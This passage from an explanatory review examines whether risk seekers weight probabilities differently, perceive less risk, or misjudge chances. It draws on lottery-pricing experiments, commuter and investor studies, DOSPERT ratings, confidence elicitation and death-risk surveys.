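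This is the most direct statement of the claim in the literature, and it has the advantage that a person's prices for gains do not determine their prices for losses. But inferring weights from prices requires an assumption about utility. Someone for whom each extra dollar adds less utility, over losses as well as gains, would also be cautious in both tasks, even if they weighted every probability correctly. The correlation is therefore better evidence for a general attitude to risk than for weighting as the cause.

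Among the women in Bruhin and colleagues' data, the type with the higher curve for gains had a δ of 0.75 for losses, and the type with the lower curve had a δ of 1.26. A higher δ means more weight on the larger loss. The first type thus gave the worse outcome less weight than the second did, for both gains and losses, as Shead and Hodgins would predict. However, the standard errors are between 0.22 and 0.31, so the two types may not really differ in this way, and the men's types show no such contrast.

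*Impulsive decision-making predicts the course of substance-related and addictive disorders* found a different pattern in two groups of people with such disorders. Both groups probably discounted gains less than a control group did, which means they were more risk-seeking for gains. The estimated probabilities of this were 84% and 88%, and they dropped to 77% and 65% when the analysis did not start from an expectation of a small difference. The evidence was stronger for losses, with a 98% probability for each group that it discounted them less than the controls did, which means it was more cautious about losses. Being risk-seeking for gains therefore does not seem to guarantee that a person gives little weight to losses.

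### Telling utility from weighting

Most of these results depend on splitting a person's prices into a utility curve and a weighting curve, and the split can be arbitrary. Take any set of gambles that pay a prize or nothing. If a person's utility is x^r, the price as a fraction of the prize is

price / prize = w(p)^(1/r)

A second person with linear utility and a weighting curve equal to w(p)^(1/r) would name the same price as the first person for each of these gambles. Adding different prizes does not help tell the two apart, since with this form of utility each price grows in proportion to the prize.

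All the gambles in the Emory experiment were of this kind. The analysis separates utility from weighting by assuming that the weighting curve has exactly the shape of the γ and δ formula, and by making an assumption about how people's errors arise. The resulting estimates can be extreme and still offset each other, as they do for the woman with a δ of 5. Her fitted curve gives an even chance a weight of 0.83, which looks like extreme optimism, but her utility exponent is 0.27, which looks like extreme caution. Together they put her price for an even chance of 1,000 units at about 508, so she is almost exactly risk-neutral. A simpler description of that price is that she values money and chance in the ordinary way.

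Gambles whose lower payoff is above zero make it easier to separate the utility curve from the weighting curve, because bending one no longer has the same effect as bending the other, but they don't remove the problem entirely. Bruhin and colleagues estimated a δ of 0.87 and a utility exponent of 1.04 for their first Zurich group, and a δ of 1.30 and an exponent of 0.44 in Beijing. Both sets of estimates give a price of about 9.2 yuan for an even chance of 15 or 4 yuan, slightly below the expected value of 9.5, even though the Beijing students look much more optimistic by δ alone. The prices differ more for long shots, at about 6.0 and 6.8 yuan when the chance of winning 15 yuan is 5%. The Beijing estimates also have a standard error several times larger, which suggests that the data left more room for a change in one parameter to offset a change in another.

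A different problem arises when researchers use the same lottery choices to decide who is a risk seeker and to estimate the curves. In a group of risk-neutral people, for example, half might overstate their price for the €15 ticket by €1 and say €8.50, while the other half understate it by €1 and say €6.50. If utility is linear, their apparent δs are 1.31 and 0.76, almost the same as those of the two people in the worked example. A researcher who labels the first half risk seekers will find that risk seekers have a higher curve, although the two halves differ only in their errors. Some economists go further and attribute much of the curve's shape to noise. Even when answers are accurate, high prices have to raise δ, the utility exponent or both, so a link between risk seeking and a high curve is partly true by construction.

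### Designs that avoid these problems

The tradeoff method, which Peter Wakker and Daniel Deneffe introduced in 1996, lets researchers measure utility without knowing how a person weights the chances. A researcher first asks what prize would make an even chance of that prize or €0 as good as an even chance of €15 or €5. If the person says €22, the researcher replaces the €15 with €22 and asks again. Say the person now answers €30. In both comparisons, a better prize makes up for the same drop in the worse outcome, from €5 to €0, and the weights are the same. So whatever the weights are, the step from €15 to €22 must be worth as much to this person as the step from €22 to €30.

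With those steps known, the researcher looks for the chance p at which the person is indifferent between a sure €22 and a gamble that pays €30 with chance p and €15 otherwise. Since €22 lies halfway between the two in utility, the person must give that chance a weight of 0.5. A person who names 40% therefore overweights that chance, and the curvature of their utility cannot explain it. Jiang reports that Bleichrodt and Pinto (2000) measured utility and weighting without assuming a formula for either, and found that the typical weighting curve, steep at both ends and flat in the middle, holds for individuals as well as for the group average. The drawback of this method is that mistakes carry over, because each question builds on an earlier answer.

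Another approach uses choices that no utility curve can explain. Many people prefer a sure €30 to an 80% chance of €40, but prefer a 20% chance of €40 to a 25% chance of €30. The second pair is the first with both chances divided by four. In expected utility theory, this division shrinks the value of both options by the same factor, so it cannot reverse the preference. The reversal, known as the common-ratio effect, therefore suggests that people weight the chances. *Is it All Connected?* measured weighting through this effect and a related one, and found that it correlates strongly with risk aversion. This is good evidence that weighting contributes to differences in risk attitude. It is weaker evidence about δ, because the effect depends on how sharply the weighting curve bends near certainty as well as on its height.

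With either method, researchers may still sort people by the same noisy answers they go on to analyse. To avoid this, they need a separate measure of boldness. They can classify people by half of the gambles and estimate the curves from the other half, which removes the effect of random error. They can also measure boldness without lotteries, as Capra and colleagues did with questionnaires. Bleichrodt, L'Haridon and Van Ass (2018), in *The Risk Attitudes of Professional Athletes*, compared people by profession and linked athletes' optimism to their success. Their groups existed before anyone priced a gamble, so the comparison is not circular. Optimism may help athletes succeed, but success may also make them optimistic.

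Comparisons between men and women have the same advantage. In both Zurich groups, Bruhin and colleagues found that women's δ for gains was lower than men's (by 0.15 and 0.13), while their utility exponents did not differ significantly. The women gave the worse outcome more weight, as the weak version of the claim predicts if women are more cautious. But the difference did not appear in Beijing, and δ for losses did not differ significantly between the sexes in any of the three data sets.

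## Do risk seekers see less risk in the same option?

Researchers infer decision weights from choices, so the weights can't show how risky an option looks to the person choosing it. To find that out, researchers ask people to rate options and compare the ratings with what the same people are willing to do. A common framework for this is the risk-return model, which psychologists adapted from finance:

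willingness = a × expected benefit − b × perceived risk

Here a is how strongly the expected benefit attracts a person, and b is the person's attitude to perceived risk. A positive b means that risk puts the person off, and a negative b means that it attracts them. The variance of an investment's returns is the same for every investor, but Weber, Blais and Betz (2002), in *A Domain-specific Risk-attitude Scale*, let perceived risk differ between people and between situations. (They write the last term with a plus sign, so their b is negative for people who dislike risk.)

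Suppose Anna and Ben are considering a rafting trip. Both have an a of 1 and a b of 0.5, and both rate the benefit at 4 out of 6. Anna rates the risk at 5, so her willingness is 4 − 2.5 = 1.5. Ben rates it at 2, so his is 4 − 1 = 3. Ben is more likely to book because he sees less risk, even though each point of perceived risk lowers his willingness as much as it lowers Anna's.

Ben could reach the same willingness in other ways. He could rate the risk at 5, as Anna does, but have a b of only 0.2. Or he could share her risk rating and her b but expect a benefit of 5.5. To tell these cases apart, researchers need each person's ratings of many options. They can then estimate b from how much willingness falls as perceived risk rises among options with the same expected benefit.

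### Commuters and uncertain trains

Weber and Bottom (1989) used a simpler test, which Weber and Milliman summarise. They gave people 28 pairs of lotteries with equal expected values, and compared the lottery each person preferred with the one they judged riskier. They then turned all the gains into losses. Most people's preferences reversed, as prospect theory predicts. But 76% were averse to perceived risk or neutral towards it in both versions, and only one person switched from avoiding the lotteries they judged riskier to choosing them.

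Weber and Milliman then tried the idea on 54 members of the University of Chicago community who had commuted there by train. In interviews of about an hour, the participants imagined a 60-minute journey that cost $3 and answered three sets of questions:

- They named the fare they would pay for trains that were 5 to 40 minutes faster or slower. This shows how much they value time when nothing is uncertain.
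- They compared trains with uncertain arrival times, for example by naming the chance of saving 40 minutes that would be as good as an 80% chance of saving 15. This gives their utility curve.
- They looked at 12 pairs of faster trains and 12 pairs of slower ones. The trains in a pair had the same average arrival time, but one was less predictable. Participants said which train they preferred and, at a different point, which was riskier. The interviewers left "risky" undefined.

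Weber and Milliman classified each person's risk attitude in three ways, once for time savings and once for delays. Utility curvature is the traditional measure. Relative risk attitude is the curvature that remains after allowing for how much the person values the minutes themselves. Perceived-risk attitude depends on whether the person chose the train they had judged less risky, or the one they had judged riskier, in at least 10 of the 12 pairs. The last column below, calculated from the category sizes, shows how often a person's two classifications would agree if they were unrelated.

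| Measure | Same for savings and delays | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Utility curvature | 22% | 26% |
| Relative risk attitude | 37% | 30% |
| Perceived-risk attitude | 76% | 35% |

The shape of a person's utility curve for time savings did not help predict its shape for delays. Perceived-risk attitude was far more consistent, and agreement rose to 87% under a looser rule that required only 7 of the 12 pairs. Noise may explain some of this difference, because each utility curve came from only five answers and two raters classified the curves by eye.

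Perceived-risk attitude was steadier because many commuters changed their minds about which train was risky. For delays, 85% of judgments named the unpredictable train as riskier, and 62% of choices favoured the predictable one. For time savings, 61% of choices favoured the unpredictable train, but 34% of judgments named the predictable train as riskier, apparently because some commuters saw the danger as missing out on a large saving. In 184 of those 219 judgments, the commuter preferred the unpredictable train, and so chose the one that looked safer to them, although an observer would call the choice risk-seeking.

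Other commuters preferred the train they considered riskier. Commuters named the unpredictable train as riskier in 385 judgments about time savings, and they preferred it anyway in 183 of these. Twelve of the 54 commuters consistently chose the train they considered riskier, both for savings and for delays.

Changes in perceived risk may also explain part of the fourfold pattern. Mellers, Schwartz and Weber (1997), as described by Weber and colleagues, found that most people see a lottery as riskier than a sure gain, but see a sure loss as riskier than a lottery. In both cases, these people avoid the option they see as riskier. Others see lotteries as about equally risky for gains and losses, but dislike that risk for gains and seek it for losses.

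### Investors after gains and losses

In their second experiment, Weber and Milliman studied whether a run of gains or losses changes what looks risky. The 24 participants, 22 of them MBA students, believed they were testing a stock-market program. They took part in two sessions on different days, each with $100,000 of play money and ten investment periods. In each period, they could put any portion of the money into one of six fictitious companies, and the rest earned 5% a year. The program manipulated prices so that the chosen stock mostly rose in one session and mostly fell in the other, by up to 8% per period. Four times per session, participants rated the riskiness of every stock from 0 to 100.

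Participants kept the same investment as in the previous period 55% of the time in the winning session, compared with 30% in the losing session. Their risk ratings were also less stable in the losing session, where the first and last ratings correlated at 0.02, compared with 0.33 in the winning session.

Weber and Milliman measured each person's perceived-risk attitude by correlating their risk ratings with the investments they chose next. In both sessions, fifteen people tended to choose stocks they rated as less risky and five tended to choose stocks they rated as riskier. The other four switched between sessions. So 83% were consistent, but chance would produce about 59% because so many people were risk-averse. A stricter rule, which counted people as averse or seeking only if the correlation was statistically significant, gave 79% agreement, compared with 38% by chance.

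The five people who sought perceived risk put an average of 83% of their money into stocks, compared with 46% for the fifteen who avoided it. The first group is very small, but its members took more risk even though they tended to pick stocks they considered risky, so low perceived risk can't be the only reason people take risks. In *Personality and risk taking*, Weber (2001) nevertheless concludes from the wider research that people differ more in how much risk they perceive than in their attitude to it.

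### What people mean by "risky"

The investors all saw the same kinds of company data but disagreed about which stocks were risky. When Weber and Milliman used one formula to predict everyone's ratings from the data, it explained 18% of the variation in the winning session and 13% in the losing one. Separate formulas for each investor explained an average of 82% and 76%. Some of that improvement must be overfitting, because each investor gave only 24 ratings per session and there were about 15 possible predictors. But the disagreement is clear even for a single indicator, beta, which measures how strongly a stock moves with the market. The correlation between beta and risk ratings was 0.99 for one investor and −0.25 for another.

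On average, people seem to judge an investment's risk mainly by the chance of losing money. In *What Drives Risk Perception?*, finance professionals and laypeople rated nine investments from bar charts of their yearly returns. The chance of a loss explained 84.8% of the variation between the nine average ratings among the professionals and 78.7% among the laypeople, much more than measures such as the largest possible loss. The ratings did not depend on variance. An investment with frequent small losses and occasional large gains therefore tended to look riskier than one with frequent gains and a few very large losses.

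Those percentages describe averages over thousands of people. Once each person's average rating is subtracted, differences between the nine investments account for only about 5% of the variation in the professionals' individual ratings and less than 4% in the laypeople's. The rest is noise and differences in what people consider risky.

In the first of four studies in *The Psychological Drivers of Self-Reported Risk Preference* (Rolison, 2023), 202 Americans rated the benefits and risks of 12 activities, and how likely they would be to do each one. They then explained their answers in writing. For the risk ratings, 57% mentioned the harm an activity could do, 34% the risk of bad consequences, 14% intuition and 12% experience. In a later study, people chose from a list the considerations they had used, and did so again about a month later. Their two answers about a given consideration matched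 about 82% of the time, so people's ideas of what makes something risky seem fairly stable.

If Anna rates the rafting trip at 5 and Ben rates it at 2, they may therefore disagree less than it seems. Anna may be thinking about how bad an accident would be and Ben about how likely one is. They may also use the scale differently, since it doesn't define how much danger a 5 means. Asking people which of two options is riskier, as Weber and Milliman did with the trains, avoids the second problem, but it can't show that one person sees more risk overall than another.

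### Do bolder people give lower ratings?

To find out whether risk seekers see less risk than other people, researchers have to compare people as well as options. *What Drives Risk Perception?* reports a correlation of −0.40 between perceived risk and willingness to invest, calculated after removing each person's average from the data. This correlation shows that people prefer the investments that look safer to them, which could be true even if risk seekers and risk-averse people gave the same ratings on average.

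*A Domain-Specific Risk-Taking (DOSPERT) scale for adult populations* (Blais and Weber, 2006) found that willingness to take risks varied about seven times as much within a person as between people.

Weber and colleagues compared men and women using early versions of the DOSPERT questionnaire. Men report taking more risks in most domains, and comparing the sexes again avoids grouping people by the answers being studied. The table shows average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5 in a sample of about 350 people.

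| Domain | Willingness, men | Willingness, women | Perceived risk, men | Perceived risk, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 2.75 | 2.38 | 2.43 | 2.69 |
| Gambling | 1.82 | 1.48 | 4.00 | 4.08 |
| Health and safety | 2.45 | 2.04 | 3.52 | 3.98 |
| Recreation | 2.80 | 2.49 | 3.05 | 3.39 |
| Ethics | 1.98 | 1.75 | 3.55 | 3.75 |
| Social | 3.54 | 3.71 | 1.99 | 1.97 |

In four of the six domains, men were more willing than women to take risks and saw less risk. Men were also more willing to gamble, and women were more willing to take social risks, but perceived risk did not differ significantly between men and women in either domain. Weber and colleagues, who also asked about expected benefits, conclude that men and women differ in risk-taking more because they perceive different risks and benefits than because they have different attitudes to perceived risk. Gambling is the domain closest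 to the lotteries that economists use, and the gambling result fits this conclusion only if men expect more benefit from gambling than women do.

A rating of overall riskiness combines how likely harm is with how bad it would be. Harris, Jenkins and Glaser (2006) measured the two separately in *Gender Differences in Risk Assessment*. They asked 657 students how likely they were to do various risky activities, how likely a bad outcome was, how severe it would be, and how enjoyable the activity would be if nothing went wrong. The table shows how each of the last three judgments correlated, across students, with their stated likelihood of doing the activity.

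| Domain | Likelihood of harm | Severity of harm | Enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.28 | −0.32 | 0.29 |
| Health | −0.28 | −0.15 | 0.26 |
| Recreation | −0.30 | −0.03 | 0.53 |
| Social | −0.23 | −0.25 | 0.32 |

Students who were more willing to take risks thought harm was less likely in every domain. This directly supports a link between willingness and perceived risk, but the link is modest. The judged likelihood of harm alone accounts for 5% to 9% of the differences in willingness, and for recreation it matters much less than expected enjoyment.

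Measurement noise probably makes the link look weaker than it is. When Weber and colleagues retested students after a month, the two sets of recreation scores correlated at 0.80 for willingness and 0.56 for perceived risk. If Harris and colleagues' ratings were about as reliable, the true correlation between willingness and judged likelihood in recreation would be about −0.45.

Harris and colleagues also tested whether men were more willing than women to take risks because they judged harm less likely. Among people who gave the same likelihood ratings, the correlation between sex and willingness was smaller by about a third for health, a quarter for recreation and an eighth for gambling. The judged likelihood of harm can therefore explain only part of the difference between men and women.

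Harris and colleagues also asked about long shots with a small, certain downside, such as calling a radio station to win money. Women were more willing than men to try these and thought success more likely, so they were not more pessimistic in general. Across all the students, willingness to try a long shot correlated with the judged chance of success (r = 0.32). People who are more willing to take a chance thus tend to think bad outcomes less likely and good outcomes more likely.

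### Do people call an option safe because they want it?

These correlations may arise because people are bolder when they see little risk, but the influence could also run the other way. Someone who has decided to go rafting may call it safe to justify the decision. Harris and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes beliefs about risk shape willingness, and that their data cannot rule out the reverse. Weber and Milliman likewise say their experiments do not establish that perceived risk causes choices.

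Some of the ratings seem to reflect general liking or dislike. Students who thought a bad outcome would be severe also tended to think it likely (average correlation 0.40), even though severity and likelihood are logically separate. Harris and colleagues compare this to "belief overkill", the tendency to think that all the good arguments are on one side of a dispute. People also call a sure loss riskier than a lottery. Since a sure loss involves no uncertainty, they may simply mean that it is worse.

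Justification can't explain everything, though. If people simply called the activities they enjoy safe, enjoyment should correlate strongly and negatively with the judged likelihood of harm. The average correlation was only −0.10, although it reached about −0.2 for recreation. The twelve commuters and five investors who consistently preferred the options they considered riskier were not calling their choices safe either. Weber and colleagues also found that investing and gambling formed separate groups in students' ratings of willingness but not in their ratings of risk, which suggests that the students did not just repeat their willingness ratings when they rated risk.

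Changing the order of the questions doesn't settle the matter, because it doesn't determine the order of people's thoughts. Someone who rates willingness first may already have considered the danger, and someone who rates the risk first may already know that they want to go. Rolison varied the order with 609 people, about half of whom rated their willingness before the risks and benefits. When people rated risks before benefits, each extra point of perceived risk lowered willingness by 0.63 points, compared with 0.43 when they rated benefits first, so an estimate of b depends partly on the order of the questions.

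People's explanations also cast doubt on the risk-return model as a description of how they decide. When participants in Rolison's first study explained their willingness, fewer mentioned risk (21%) or harm (11%) than rewards (29%), their own expected behaviour (29%) or past experience (24%). When a different group chose from a list, 67% selected risk, perhaps because the list reminded them of it. About 30% of the people in the first study also mentioned risk when explaining their benefit ratings, and they tended to expect less benefit. If people lower their benefit ratings because of the danger, the model counts part of the effect of perceived risk as an effect of expected benefit.

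### When is a low rating a mistake?

Even if Ben's low rating comes first and makes him willing to go rafting, he may be right. An experienced rafter is in less danger than a beginner on the same river, and losing a day's pay at the races matters less to someone with savings. Two people can therefore give different ratings and both be accurate about their own situation. If one of them is wrong, the cautious person may be overestimating the risk.

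To show that risk seekers underestimate a danger, researchers need their estimates as percentages or frequencies, along with a record of how often the harm happens to people like them. Ratings can't show this, including the likelihood ratings that Harris and colleagues collected on a scale from "not at all" to "extremely".

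## Are risk seekers wrong about the probabilities?

To test whether risk seekers misjudge probabilities more than other people do, researchers would measure each person's risk attitude in one task and ask them to estimate probabilities in another. They would then subtract the true probabilities from the estimates and check whether the errors are larger for people who seek more risk. The tasks have to be separate so that one careless answer can't affect both measures. Researchers also need a way of asking for probabilities in which risk attitude doesn't affect the answers, as it does with some of the most common methods.

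### How boldness distorts stated beliefs

Economists often let people bet on their beliefs, so that they have a reason to think carefully. Murad, Sefton and Starmer (2014), in *How do risk attitudes affect measured confidence?*, had people answer a quiz question and then choose between various sure sums and a bet that paid £10 if their answer was right. A risk-neutral person who is 67% confident will prefer any sum above £6.70 to the bet, so we can work out their confidence from the sums they accept. But suppose Anna and Ben are both 67% confident and have the utility curves that could explain their ticket prices. Anna will accept £6.06 instead of the bet, while Ben will want £7.45. If we treat these amounts as measures of confidence, Ben will seem much more confident than Anna, although their beliefs are the same.

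Another method is the quadratic scoring rule. In the version that Heger and Papageorge (2015), in *We Should Totally Open a Restaurant*, used, the payment is

10 − 10 × (reported probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A risk-neutral person earns the most on average by reporting exactly what they believe. But a report of 50% earns 7.5 whatever happens, so risk-averse people drift towards it. If Anna and Ben both believe that an event has a 70% chance, Anna will report about 68% and Ben about 76%. If they believe the chance is 30%, they will report about 32% and 24%. The rule makes risk seekers look more certain than they are, which resembles optimism when the good outcome is likely and pessimism when it is unlikely.

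Researchers can avoid this problem in two ways. One is Wakker's procedure, which matches the bet with a known chance of the same prize. Because the prize is the same on both sides, the utility curve doesn't affect the match, and neither does the weighting curve if the person weights both chances in the same way. The other is to ask for a probability without paying for accuracy. With no payment at stake, risk attitude should not distort the answer, but people have less reason to try hard.

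### When the odds are known

A fair coin is a simple test because everyone can know the right answer. Jouini, Ben Mansour and colleagues (2008), in *Are Risk Averse Agents More Optimistic?*, analysed face-to-face interviews in which 1,536 adults imagined a game where they would flip a coin ten times and win €10 for each head. They said how many times they expected to win, "according to your experience and your luck", and how much they would pay to play. On average, they expected 3.93 wins instead of 5, and would pay €11.96 for a game with an expected value of €50.

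People who expected more wins offered more money, as the claim about risk seekers predicts. But a high offer may reflect a high guess as well as a taste for gambling. To separate the two, Jouini and colleagues calculated each person's risk aversion from both the offer and the guess, and found the reverse. Groups who expected more wins tended to be more risk-averse, with a rank correlation of 0.9. This correlation is between nine group averages, one for each guess from one win to nine, so the correlation between individuals is probably much weaker. In a statistical model that allows for noisy answers, the average believed chance of heads was about 37%. It fell to about 30% when people's beliefs were weighted by their risk tolerance, so more risk-tolerant people tended to be more pessimistic.

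This result contradicts the claim and comes from a large sample, but the calculation may have produced it. For someone who offers €12, the formula gives a risk aversion of 0.42 if they expect four wins and 0.76 if they expect six. Someone who carelessly guesses too high will therefore look both more optimistic and more risk-averse, even if optimism and risk aversion are unrelated. The statistical model has a similar weakness, because most offers were low, and a person with a low offer can look nearly risk-neutral only if their guess is also low. The survey included separate questions about risk aversion, which Jouini and colleagues used to check the offers. Comparing those answers with the guesses would be a fairer test.

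The survey also provides little evidence about risk seekers. Only 95 answers had an offer and a guess that together implied risk neutrality or risk seeking, and the model treats these as noise around a risk-averse attitude.

Heger and Papageorge measured optimism without using prices. They showed 125 people in St. Louis computerised jars of black and white balls and asked for the chances of drawing various numbers of white ones. The participants knew what was in each jar. In another round, white balls also improved their chance of winning $10. If someone's estimates were higher in that round, Heger and Papageorge counted the increase as optimism. They compared each person's answers with that person's own earlier ones, so errors from poor arithmetic or a habit of answering close to 50% would largely cancel out.

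In a simple comparison, the prize did not change the average estimate, although some individuals became more optimistic and others more pessimistic. Most people apparently don't think a known chance is higher just because they would profit from it. Heger and Papageorge did not compare these shifts with risk attitude, so their experiment can't show whether the optimists were also more risk-seeking. For known odds, the only estimate of the correlation has the opposite sign from the claim, and the way it was calculated affects it too much for its size to be reliable.

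### When people judge their own chances

Outside the laboratory, the chance of success often depends on a person's own ability, so people can also err by overestimating their own performance. Heger and Papageorge call this overconfidence and distinguish it from optimism, which they define as overestimating the chance of an outcome because one would like it to happen. In another part of their experiment, people answered questions from an IQ quiz book without learning which answers were right, and each correct answer added a white ball to the jar. If people gave white a higher chance than they had given it for a visible jar with the same contents, Heger and Papageorge counted the difference as overconfidence.

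People who were more optimistic also tended to be more overconfident, by 6.6 points for every extra 10 points of optimism. Both measures subtract the same earlier answer, so an error in that answer could create a false link, but the link remained when the researchers handled the earlier answer differently. In another version of the experiment, correct answers added white balls, which improved the chance of a prize, as when an entrepreneur's skill affects profits. Blaming the errors in that version entirely on overconfidence would have misclassified 29% of the cases, for example by calling an underconfident person overconfident.

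The Nottingham experiment by Murad and colleagues comes closest to the ideal test. Their 86 participants first priced 25 lotteries with known odds, and the researchers used these prices to estimate each person's utility exponent, γ and δ. The participants then answered questions about which of two cities had the larger population. After each question, 46 of them wrote down their confidence as a percentage, with no payment for accuracy. The other 40 made the £10 bets described above.

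| Measure of confidence | Average confidence minus share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| Unpaid statement | −2.7 points |
| Price of the bet, read as a probability | −21.2 points |
| Price of the bet, corrected for risk attitude | −8.6 points |

People's bets made them look severely underconfident, but more than half of that apparent error disappeared once Murad and colleagues allowed for each person's risk attitude. The uncorrected figures were also implausible, because nearly half of the people who bet had an average confidence below 50%, even though anyone can be right half the time by guessing between two cities.

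The unpaid statements are more useful for studying risk types, because people had no money riding on them. People with a higher utility exponent in the lotteries, and so a greater taste for risk, stated higher confidence in the quiz. The estimated effect is 12.5 points per unit of the exponent, which would make Ben about 7 points more confident than Anna if they were otherwise alike. People with a higher γ were also more confident. Confidence also tended to rise with δ, the height of the weighting curve, but the statistical significance of this effect depended on which other variables the analysis included. A simpler measure, the average price people put on the lotteries, also rose with confidence.

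The relationship between risk attitudes and confidence held when Murad and colleagues controlled for the share of questions each person answered correctly, so bolder people were not more confident just because they knew more about cities. The three risk parameters together accounted for about a fifth of the variation in average confidence, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.45. With only 45 people in the analysis, the true correlation could plausibly be between about 0.2 and 0.65.

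Higher confidence is sometimes more accurate. On the easier questions, people's average confidence was 11.5 points below their success rate, and on the harder ones it was 7 points above it. A bold person who is a few points more confident in every answer is therefore more accurate than most people on easy questions and less accurate on hard ones. The correlation may arise partly because cautious people underestimate themselves.

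An earlier experiment found no link between risk attitude and confidence. Blavatskyy (2009), as described by Murad and colleagues, gave people a ten-question quiz and then let them choose how to be paid. They could win if a randomly chosen answer was right, or take a lottery whose chance of winning equalled their actual share of correct answers. The prize was the same, so people had a reason to prefer one option only if they misjudged their score or disliked unknown odds. Most chose the lottery, which suggests underconfidence, and their choices were not significantly related to their risk attitude in a separate task. This design is less open to distortion than a sure-sum bet, but it records only one choice per person, so it could easily miss a moderate correlation.

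*Differential pathways from personality to risk-taking* (He and Lei, 2025) reports a correlation of similar size for a different kind of overconfidence. In the study, 110 students in Chengdu answered ten factual questions, such as the year of Mozart's birth, by giving a range they were 90% sure contained the answer. Well-judged ranges would miss about one answer in ten, but the students' ranges missed six. The students also bet on 18 rolls of a die, picking either one number for a possible 1,000 units or up to four numbers for smaller amounts. Students whose ranges missed more answers made more of the risky bets on one or two numbers (r = 0.41).

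However, the students knew the odds of the die, and nobody asked them to estimate those odds. Too narrow a range shows too much certainty, which is different from thinking that a good outcome is likely. In the usual version of the game, a losing bet costs as much as a winning bet pays, so a bet on a single number loses 667 units on average, while a bet on four numbers gains 33. The students who chose the long shots may have liked risk, or they may have played badly for the same reasons that they gave poor answers.

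He and Lei also tested whether overconfidence explains the link between personality and risk-taking. Extraverted students made more risky bets, and overconfidence statistically accounted for 20.5% of that association. The share was 72.8% for negative emotionality, the tendency to feel anxious and low, but the simple correlation between negative emotionality and risky betting was only −0.16 and not statistically significant. Since the study measured everything only once, it can't show that personality makes people overconfident, or that overconfidence then makes them take risks. He and Lei also cite recent evidence that overconfidence may not be a stable trait.

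### Unskilled gamblers and new businesses

Misjudging one's chances can lead to bold choices. In *How Do Beliefs about Skill Affect Risky Decisions?* by Bruhin, Santos-Pinto and Staubli (2018), 319 students in Lausanne took a reasoning test in groups of 20. Each student's rank in the group, which they were not told, set their chance of winning a "skill" gamble, from 5% for the two lowest scorers to 95% for the two highest. The students priced both skill gambles and "luck" gambles with stated odds. A student who judged their rank correctly should pay the same for a skill gamble and a luck gamble with the same prizes and chance of winning. The table gives the results for each fifth of the students, with beliefs calculated from the average errors that the researchers report.

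| True chance of winning | Average stated belief | Belief inferred from prices | Extra price for the skill gamble (Swiss francs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48% | 47% | 16.8 |
| 30% | 51% | 49% | 10.7 |
| 50% | 53% | 56% | 4.5 |
| 70% | 56% | 53% | −9.7 |
| 90% | 64% | 63% | −25.4 |

The weakest students greatly overestimated their chances and overpaid for the skill gambles, while the strongest underestimated theirs and underpaid. Across individuals, the error in stated beliefs had a correlation of 0.67 with the extra price. The correlation was 0.80 for beliefs inferred from prices, but part of it arises because the same prices are used to calculate both the belief error and the extra price.

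A student who overpaid was not necessarily a risk seeker. Bruhin and colleagues found that risk attitude in the luck gambles was unrelated to skill, so the weakest students took too much risk without being more risk-seeking than the others. The experiment collected the data needed for the ideal test, but the paper does not report how risk attitude correlates with the errors in belief. Skill explains about 70% of the variation in the stated errors, so risk attitude can explain at most about 30%. Relative to their true chances, men's stated beliefs were about 8 points higher than women's, but the beliefs inferred from prices showed no significant difference.

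People who start businesses are also betting on themselves, and on average they overestimate their chances. Heger and Papageorge cite a study by Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988) in which 80% of new entrepreneurs put their chance of success at 70% or higher, although roughly two-thirds of such businesses fail within a few years. Even if the other 20% thought they had no chance at all, the average estimate would be at least 56%, compared with an actual success rate of about one-third.

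That is a large error, but it doesn't show that people who like risk are more optimistic. Suppose people overestimate their prospects as often as they underestimate them. Those who overestimate will be more likely to start a business, so a survey of founders will find mostly optimists, even if founders like risk no more than employees do. Closing a business also isn't always a failure, since some owners sell the business or take a better job.

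Later experiments randomly varied what success depends on. According to Bruhin and colleagues' summary, Camerer and Lovallo (1999) found that more people enter a competitive market when their payoff depends on their quiz skills than when it depends on chance. Moore and Cain (2007) found that people think they are better than others at an easy quiz and enter more often, but think they are worse at a hard one and enter less often. This is hard to explain by a fixed link between boldness and optimism, since the same kind of person can seem bold or timid depending on the difficulty of the task.

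### Estimates of real dangers

Official statistics provide the true probabilities of some physical dangers. *Perception of own death risk* (Andersson and Lundborg, 2007) compared people's estimates of their own risk of dying with the actual rate for their sex and age group. Low-risk groups overestimated their risk of dying on the road, while high-risk groups underestimated it. Every group underestimated its overall risk of death. The Overcoming Bias blog post *Death Risk Biases* describes these results as "very standard".

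Andersson (2011), in a follow-up also called *Perception of Own Death Risk*, analysed 920 Swedes' answers to a postal survey. The questionnaire gave the average annual risk of dying in a car crash as 7 in 100,000 and asked people to estimate their own. The actual rates of road death were about 3 in 100,000 for women and 10 in 100,000 for men. Women in every age group but the youngest overestimated their risk, and men in every age group underestimated theirs.

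These averages are geometric means, which limit the influence of extreme answers. A few people gave very high figures, including six who put their risk of dying on the road in a single year between 1% and 20%. As a result, the sample overestimates the danger on ordinary averages but underestimates it on geometric means.

The men's answers aren't proof that risk takers play down danger, because a group can be at high risk for reasons unrelated to its members' taste for risk. People who drive for a living are more exposed, and older people are less likely to survive a crash. The Swedish death rates are high among both the youngest and the oldest adults, and few people would call pensioners risk seekers. The studies also treat the group's average rate as each member's true risk, so a careful young man who says his risk is below average for young men counts as underestimating it, even if he is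 right. Likewise, Andersson found that people who drove more were less likely to give a figure below their group's rate, but their true risk is probably above that rate too.

The pattern doesn't require wishful thinking either. Suppose people start from the figure of 7 in 100,000 and move only halfway towards the truth about their own group. Women will then say 5 when the truth is 3, and men will say about 8.5 when the truth is 10. Andersson describes this as partial learning. People combine a prior belief with their experience and any specific information they have, but information is too scarce and hard to get for them to learn everything. Statisticians would call this a form of regression to the mean. When estimates track the truth imperfectly, people with an unusually high risk tend to underestimate it, and people with an unusually low risk tend to overestimate it. The Lausanne students'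 beliefs about their rank are pulled towards the middle in the same way. If every student had said 50%, the lowest fifth would have overestimated their chances by 40 points, only slightly more than they did.

Regression to the mean could even create a link between boldness and error. If risk seekers drive faster and their estimates of the danger don't rise as much as the danger itself, they will underestimate their risk even without being optimistic. The error would still be real, but better information about their own risk might be enough to correct it. To distinguish this from a bias specific to risk seekers, researchers would have to compare bold and cautious people who face the same danger.

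Studies of sensation seekers don't compare people's probability estimates with the actual probabilities. Horvath and Zuckerman (1993), for example, examined how sensation seeking relates to people's ratings of how risky activities are, but didn't use probability estimates.

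## Why would boldness and perception go together?

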